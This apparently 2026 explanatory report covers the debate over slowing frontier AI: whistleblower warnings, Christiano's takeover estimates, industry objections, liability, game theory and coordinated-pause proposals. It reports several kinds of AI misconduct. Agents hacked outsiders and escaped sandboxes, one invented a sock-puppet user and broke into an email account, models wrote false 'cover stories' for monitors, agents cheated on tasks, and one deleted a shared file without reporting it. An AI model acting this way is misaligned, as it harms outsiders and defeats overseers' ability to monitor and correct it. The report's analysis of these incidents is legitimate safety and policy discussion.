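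He did not accuse Anthropic of any particular breach. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected that to change because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also pointed to the recent hacking incidents and to models that routinely recognise when someone is testing them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his view that the safety work is real but inadequate given the pressure, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

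Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of how likely a disaster is. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He left two months before his shares there would have vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still owns equity in OpenAI.

Two senior colleagues confirmed his account of their beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals kept companies building AI anyway.

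Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. It covers ten years, whereas Coxon wrote that people in the industry feared extinction by the end of this decade. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about what recursive self-improvement could produce. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urges lawmakers to take such warnings seriously but acknowledges that outsiders can't validate them.

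Coxon's main request was that other researchers stop telling themselves that "it's happening anyway" and "call for different conditions". Fortune (2026) published a reporter's complaint that his warning left the public unsure what to do next.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that it wanted a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace the *release* of powerful models. This did not fully address Coxon's objection, which was to the race to build them.

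*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In his essay of 12 September, Amodei then proposed pacing AI development itself, but he also planned to keep building AI.

### Employees who want training to stop

By November some employees wanted much more than the July letter had asked for. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want companies to stop training new models entirely.

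The sources gave two main technical reasons. Companies reward models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is common, it undermines the method OpenAI relies on most, which is reading a model's chain of thought. Pachocki had already warned publicly that this method was becoming less reliable, but he did not go as far as these sources.

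Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to tell how many employees share their view. They also disagree about what to do. One idea is to keep frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through particular products, such as those for science. This would reduce misuse by customers, but the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

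Six days after Mills' report, Amodei confirmed part of it. He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. The employees feared that the company could not control the model itself, but Amodei said the releases were on hold because Anthropic's filters against misuse needed to improve. Such filters stop customers from using a model to plan a cyberattack, for example.

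Some employees told Mills they expect executives to choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Why Paul Christiano expects a high risk of takeover

Paul Christiano made the most detailed case for stopping some work immediately. While at OpenAI, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm, and its safety committee. He also advises CAISI, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026).

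From 9 to 11 November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series on AI safety hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions people make today, and nobody could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

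His argument starts with a surge of mathematical results that AI produced in October, which in his view exceeded the previous decade's progress. He asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates that the first six months of fully automated AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade or so. He expects this to produce superintelligence, though he calls the existing evidence very uncertain.

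Besides faster progress, Christiano's argument about an AI takeover depends on the premise that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which can teach an agent to evade human control when people stand between it and a high score. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's main example, from a UK AI Security Institute test of Claude. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, it invented a user to vouch for the code and broke into the maintainer's email.

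Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In September he put the risk of losing control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, figures he presented as a statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model. By mid-November he thought the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions. The coin-flip estimate also assumes that companies race ahead at full speed, so it is not directly comparable with the 15%.

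He wants companies to stop working on improvements to training algorithms. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now". He wants the pause to last until companies can protect their models and methods from theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly 6 to 12. He said unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

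Amodei argues that a pause would help authoritarian states. Christiano replies, in effect, that faster American research also helps those states as long as they can steal the results. If US companies later slowed down for safety, whoever had stolen their work could continue from where they had stopped.

Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that current risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice problems in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described largely the same dangers in 2016. The events of 2026 therefore shaped his timeline but not his theory, and the timeline depends on the acceleration continuing.

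### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Hinton told the Toronto audience that for most of his career he had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become smarter than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the October 2025 call to ban superintelligence. So did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who described it as a demand for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. Russell had already asked for a compulsory kill switch for any AI system that broke into other computers or copied itself, at the July 2023 Senate hearing where Amodei testified. Bengio has also sought a technical alternative through LawZero, a non-profit he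 founded in 2025 that aims to build AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

### Researchers who think the warnings miss the point

Some security specialists see the same incidents as a familiar security problem. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg would not predict the future, but considered better security a more attainable place to start than alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, warned that if 10,000 agents work together, they will eventually find a way in.

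The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also argue that people can control capable systems by ordinary means, such as restricting their access and auditing what they do. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents than restrict who can build advanced AI, because they think such restrictions would concentrate power.

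The July incident supports their point about control, because OpenAI had not applied its existing monitors to the tests. But slow adoption offers less protection when the danger arises inside an AI company. The agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used the research model.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has a more basic objection. He has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and lack an adequate model of the physical world. He wants governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave research alone. An Anthropic mathematician's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, makes it harder to argue that such models are close to their limits. Breaking into a computer also doesn't require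 skill at physical tasks, which the models may still lack.

Past false alarms are also a good reason to distrust confident dates, including Christiano's. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. But at that time nobody had measured an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic.

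### How far apart are they from the executives?

Amodei's proposals are close to those in the July letter, since embedded evaluators could provide the verification that the employees want. His waiting period is much weaker than Christiano's pause, because a company could keep using its previous model to improve its algorithms. Christiano doesn't think his pause has to wait for a law. He said it would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

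The employees who want all training to stop ask for more than any of the chief executives do. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a particular training run, but a company could go on training unless officials found the risk unacceptable. The October 2025 statement would instead forbid superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it was safe and the public supported it. Altman and Brockman would also put the burden of proof on developers, but they don't require public support.

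The security specialists' priorities overlap most with Lehane's requests for monitoring, stronger cybersecurity and prompt incident reports. Those measures would help whether the July attack was an early sign of losing control or an ordinary security failure, so lawmakers could adopt them without settling that dispute, while a ban on training more capable models would be much harder to justify without settling it first.

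## Why do Meta, Nvidia and other technology leaders reject a coordinated slowdown?

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang argued publicly against an industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and builds AI models. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train theirs. Both accept that companies should not release unsafe AI, but they think companies already have enough reason to make it safe and that each company can slow down on its own when it needs to.

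### Zuckerberg's market argument

Mark Zuckerberg argued on X that AI companies have a strong incentive to improve alignment even if nobody forces them to, because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

This argument is serious because an agent that can read a customer's email and spend her money has to be much more trustworthy than a chatbot. If it books the wrong flight or falsely reports that it finished a job, she can switch to a competitor's agent. Companies then compete partly on alignment, so more competition should improve it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, is an earlier, similar case. It came partly out of AI safety research and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

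Zuckerberg added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also thinks every company can train its models at a safe pace without waiting for the others, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling NBC News later that month that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right". If he is right, a coordinated slowdown would hold back companies with safe models because of rivals with unsafe ones.

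Zuckerberg proposes instead that companies commit most of their computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. Chips serving customers can't run research experiments at the same time, so this would slow the process that worries Amodei. But Zuckerberg was speaking for Meta, and rivals could do the opposite. A very large company may also be able to do a great deal of research with a minority of its chips.

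### Huang's case for speed

Huang spoke on the same day at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, where Amodei had just made his case for slowing down. He told the audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called speed versus safety a "false choice". He said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

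Huang does accept some regulation. At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles that week, he said that lawmakers should "regulate the products", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Regulate the products*. Under that approach, medical regulators would check an AI system that diagnoses patients, and road safety regulators would check one that drives a car. These regulators already know what harm looks like in their field. IBM and LeCun have asked for something similar.

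Product rules would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. Huang has partly addressed this gap. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) reports his view that a company that cannot contain its experiments should shut down. Taken literally, that is a harsher penalty than anything Amodei proposes, but Huang evidently thinks companies can contain their experiments.

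Huang's views on the risk have hardened. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang had earlier called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science but declined to call fears about AI a "hoax", as President Trump had. In September he told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. His earlier claim is easier to defend, because researchers have no accepted method for calculating such a risk, and without one an estimate of exactly zero is also unsupported. Dina points out that the AI companies don't use the 0% figure.

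At Dreamforce, Amodei questioned how much harm a slowdown would do. He said companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the possible value from the technology they already had, so they could gain much more even if AI stopped improving. The figure is a rough guess, but customers could clearly keep finding uses for current models for years. Huang's case for speed would be stronger if he explained what people would lose by getting the next model a few months later.

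### Other opponents, and what they stand to gain

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, objected to Anthropic's call for AI companies to set joint safety standards, as Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. A smaller company has reason to distrust standards that its largest competitors set together. The investor David Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that serve the regulated companies. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, took a middle position after interviewing both Amodei and Huang on stage, saying AI companies could set their own pace but must be held accountable.

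The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for relying on existing law in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, since most of the harmful things people might do with AI, such as hacking into the Pentagon, are already crimes. His argument addresses misuse well, but it applies less well to the July attack, which nobody ordered. The main US law against hacking punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors would struggle to apply it if no person had intended the break-in, and victims would be left to sue for damages.

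Some critics attribute the opposition to self-interest, though that would not make the market argument wrong. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, thinks Zuckerberg wants nothing to hinder Meta while it catches up with its rivals. This is plausible, but a rule that mainly slowed development of the most capable models could help Meta catch up. Nvidia's interest is clearer, since AI companies would probably buy fewer chips if they trained fewer models.

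### Who pays when an agent harms an outsider?

A customer rewards an agent for doing what she wants and has much less reason to care about what it does to other people. If her agent finishes sooner by overloading a stranger's server, she benefits while the stranger pays for the repair.

Economists call this an *external cost*, meaning a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction who never agreed to it. Pollution is the standard example. A factory that dumps waste in a river can sell its goods more cheaply because people downstream bear part of the cost of making them. Its customers may be satisfied, so competition alone gives it no reason to stop.

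The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was an unusually clear case of harm that customers' choices could not have prevented. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face had not hired those agents, so choosing a different supplier would not have protected it. OpenAI's customers couldn't have prevented the attack either, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Meta may have had a similar incident. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

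Developers suffer some of this harm themselves. OpenAI's agents broke into its own network too, so the company had a selfish reason to prevent the attack, but that self-interest did not reflect the full harm to everyone else.

This can lead a company to spend too little on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million a year. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year that the developer's agents do $500 million of damage to outsiders, an average of $5 million a year. Society as a whole is better off with the safeguard, but a developer that never has to pay for the damage saves $2 million a year by going without it. Liability changes the developer's decision only if it expects to pay at least 40% of the damage, because 40% of $5 million equals the safeguard's $2 million cost.

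### Does liability reach the developer?

Zuckerberg could reply that developers do end up paying, because a company that carelessly harms a stranger can generally be sued. In August, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. Liability can also change how a technology company designs its products. The Express Tribune reports that the settlement would require a daily limit on teenagers' use of the platforms.

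But it took a long time, as many of the states had sued in 2023 over practices that were already years old. They also knew whom to sue, and millions of users were affected. The victim of an AI agent may not know there is anyone to sue. Some of Claude's victims had not noticed the break-in, and Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. In the example above, if victims identified the developer only a third of the time, the developer would expect to pay too little for the safeguard to be worth buying.

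Reputational pressure works faster, as when OpenAI's disclosure was enough to make Anthropic, a competitor, search its own test runs for similar cases. This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that companies respond to public pressure. However, such pressure depends on someone disclosing the incident, and a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep quiet.

Neither works for the worst outcomes. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, and if AI killed everyone, as Coxon and Hubinger fear it might, nobody would be left to sue. The market argument is therefore most convincing for ordinary faulty products, which are not Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow AI down.

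### How much do competing agents cheat?

If competition makes agents safe, that should show in how they behave. On 1 December the security start-up Gray Swan published results that allow a rough check. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to complete a task instead of doing it properly. The company gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated.

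*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is a small negative externality, because whoever assigned the task got the space while the other team lost its file.

The rates varied enormously:

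| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top is uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance.

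Competition for many of the same customers has clearly not forced all of these companies to offer agents that rarely cheat, which is evidence against relying on the market alone. But the market may still have an effect. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line and may have had less safety training. Zuckerberg could fairly say that the industry is improving without a new law.

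The results don't show why models are cheating less. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and their agents also caused the most publicised incidents of the summer. The two companies may have reduced cheating to win customers, to repair their reputations, to satisfy governments or because their own staff were worried. To separate these motives, researchers would at least need to know whether customers had stopped using the models that cheat most.

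Most public safety data still comes from the developers, so customers have also had little information with which to identify and reward safer models. Independent tests like Gray Swan's should make Zuckerberg's argument stronger than it has been so far, at least for harm to the buyer. Even with such tests, "safe" can mean different things. Gray Swan also tests *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, while Nvidia's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly.

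A low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence about whether a model will attack outsiders. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model at the top of Gray Swan's list, in simulated hacking exercises with its protective filters switched off. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models the institute examined in another set of hacking tests broke the rules. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent would still cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks.

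### Where the two sides agree

Zuckerberg, Huang and Amodei all think companies should hold back unsafe products. Weeks before telling the industry to go as fast as it could, Huang said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. Dina considers that position close to what the pacing proposals ask for.

Both sides also see some use in outside checks. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 more tests, according to Faisal. Both Nvidia and Meta later signed the White House Accord, which provides for outside auditors. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers, so it isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks.

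The dispute is over who should decide that a model is unsafe, and whether anyone should be able to overrule the company. Huang's rule depends on a company recognising the danger in time, which OpenAI's staff failed to do when they came across the agents' message board in June. An outside evaluator might have made the same mistake. But Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for METR, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the industry would not escape this trap without agreed rules, "enforced uniformly and fairly".

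## Why ask for rules instead of slowing down alone?

No law prevents Anthropic or OpenAI from slowing down, and both did so for short periods in 2026. Their leaders still want rules because a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and influence while its rivals keep their pace. According to Constantin, OpenAI argued in its November statement for shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind.

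### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally capable companies must each decide whether to pace their work or race. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each company gets 3 if both pace and 2 if both race, so both companies would prefer that both pace. But if B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing gains A one point whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

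Each company gains by breaking a promise to pace, so a promise doesn't solve the problem. A penalty for racing does, if each company expects to lose more than 1 from it. If racing always brought a penalty of 2, A would get 2 by racing if B paced and 0 if B raced. Pacing would still bring A 3 or 1, so it would be better in both cases.

A regulator will not catch every violation. If the penalty is 4 and the chance of being caught is *q*, the expected penalty is 4*q*, so the regulator must catch more than a quarter of violations to keep it above 1. With a penalty of 2, it would have to catch more than half.

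Without a penalty, even perfect detection changes nothing in this game. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

The game counts only what the companies gain or lose, so it ignores the harm that racing could do to everyone else. It also assumes that a lone racer wins, which Zuckerberg would dispute. If customers abandoned a company whose agents were unsafe, racing alone might bring it less than 3, and it would have no reason to race while its rival paced.

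Amodei's strategy for Anthropic depends on similar rewards for good behaviour. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by adopting a responsible practice, and rivals feel pressure to copy it. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

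Real companies also face the choice repeatedly, which can make cooperation easier. Suppose each company paces until the other cheats, and then both race from then on. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. Pacing is then worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But this works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing. Cooperation could also fail if one round were decisive, for example because rivals could never catch the first company to fully automate AI research.

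### What companies have done alone

Companies have still slowed down without a law, so the game is too pessimistic about what they will do for a few weeks.

In August Altman announced that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, on its newest models for two weeks. It had since resumed some of this work but was keeping its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

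The pause came when investors were reportedly disappointed with OpenAI's revenue, which was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Such pressure makes it difficult for a company to slow down alone.

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. Constantin also links the September pause to an agent that had escaped from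 a training sandbox, and quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Three days later, OpenAI delayed the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent, but the company had not yet done enough to prevent unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

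OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed, so the second pause lasted four weeks at most. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access.

OpenAI paused after incidents that it needed to deal with anyway, so its pauses are weaker evidence that a company will slow down as a precaution. Outsiders also can't easily tell a safety pause from a training run that went badly, as some online commenters pointed out in August. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save capacity. A company short of capacity may give up less by pausing some of its training.

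Zuckerberg's example is the delay of Meta's Muse agent. Delaying a product can protect the people who would have used it, but it doesn't necessarily slow the research behind the next model.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no specific incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, partly to improve the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

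Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is also trying out the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he announced it. But one day's trading is weak evidence, because other news could have moved the price.

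### Why would a six-week delay gain only two or three days?

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay.

The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying only pretraining while the rest of its research continues. Between November and January, its researchers can look for better training methods and test them, with help from existing Claude models. They can apply what they learn when pretraining starts. The new model should therefore be better than one started in November, and that improvement recovers most of the lost time.

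Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it while AI takes over AI research. In the project's median result, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait directly restricts the use of Anthropic's best model in research and, unlike the pretraining delay, it recurs.

These figures come from a model of a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland thinks the two- to three-day estimate is slightly too low. The comparison is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. If the comparison is right, slowing AI depends more on restricting research than on postponing a single training run.

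Stopping all capabilities research would gain more time but hurt Anthropic much more. With rivals only a few months behind or ahead, a long stop could take the company out of the lead without delaying the first dangerous model by much.

### Why don't the companies make their own agreement?

Siddiqui reports that in September Altman talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though the companies might find it hard to agree.

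Such a pause could also break competition law. US and European law restrict agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because these usually leave customers with less choice and higher prices. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models, a court might find the agreement illegal, even if its purpose was safety.

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. An agreement among AI companies might fare better, since courts often allow competitors to set common safety standards, but a standard for testing models is easier to defend than a joint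 decision to delay them.

The government support that Amodei asks for could be an exemption from competition law for safety agreements. Congress could also require each company to pace separately, and the companies would then not need an agreement.

The companies would still need to know whether their rivals were complying. A data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers. The 14-day wait is even harder to check from outside, because an inspector would have to know which model the researchers had used and for what. In the game above, Amodei's embedded evaluators would raise the chance of detecting a violation, and the law would impose the penalty.

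Freely downloadable models are a further problem because the company that releases one can't recall the copies. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can restrict access after discovering a danger. Once it has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Publishing weights also has benefits, as Hugging Face found when it used a downloadable model to analyse the July attack. If downloadable models are less capable than the frontier, slowing the frontier could still give people more time to prepare before dangerous abilities became freely available. But a rule that covered only the companies behind today's most capable models would have to expand as others caught up.

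### How could a coordinated pause work?

In 2023, *Coordinated pausing* proposed a pause that, unlike the one sought in that year's open letter, would begin only when tests found a sufficiently dangerous ability. Alaga and Schuett wrote the paper while both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

Suppose that company A discovers that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The scheme would work as follows:

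1. A tests the model for dangerous abilities, and the model fails.
2. A stops training and deploying it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models that are already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. A or an outside auditor notifies the other developers, which pause their work on similar models too.
4. A isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
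5. The companies resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step makes it easier for A to be honest. If A's competitors kept working, A would lose ground by reporting what it had found. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 resemble the second step, but OpenAI had no agreement that required its rivals to stop too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. In the first and weakest, companies pause voluntarily and face only public pressure if they refuse. In the second, companies agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, and a company that broke the agreement might be liable for breach of contract. In the third, a single auditor tests all the companies' models and tells every company when one fails. This might ease the competition-law problem, because rivals would not have to deal with each other directly. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and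 the pauses, with fines for companies that break the rules.

The paper suggests monitoring through whistleblower programmes and outsiders with the right to read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. The outsiders' role resembles what Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to do.

Many specialists already supported the idea. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the paper doesn't define how dangerous a capability must be to require a pause, or which models count as similar. Minor problems will repeatedly stop the whole industry if the threshold is too low, and a dangerous model will pass if it is too high.

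A company also has a reason not to look very hard for dangers in its models, since it has to pause only if it finds one. An independent auditor would help, but would need the right to test models early and often. Otherwise, the company could continue training for months before anyone discovered a danger.

The July attack exposed a more practical weakness in the design. It happened while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, which is the scheme's first step. Alaga and Schuett propose isolating a model as soon as tests reveal a dangerous ability, but by then OpenAI's agents might already have been attacking Hugging Face. A version for current agents would have to isolate them before testing begins.

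### Would slowing down let China catch up?

The most common objection to slowing down is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", days after he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Condon quotes him as saying, "we're leading China by a lot, and we're going to keep it that way."

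Countries face the same choice as the companies in the two-company game, but no court above them can impose a penalty. If the US slowed down while China raced ahead, the US would bear the disadvantages of slowing down and could still face a dangerous Chinese model.

Amodei responds by proposing both talks and *export controls*, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments, so the US has more time to take care. If talks succeed, both countries can slow down and the size of the US lead matters less. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei used his November essay to support three export-control bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

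The controls may make negotiating with China harder, because China could see them as proof that the US wants to win rather than to make AI safe. But China could also negotiate partly to have them eased, which would give the US something to offer. Amodei wants the US to keep the controls during talks, so he evidently doesn't plan to trade them away early.

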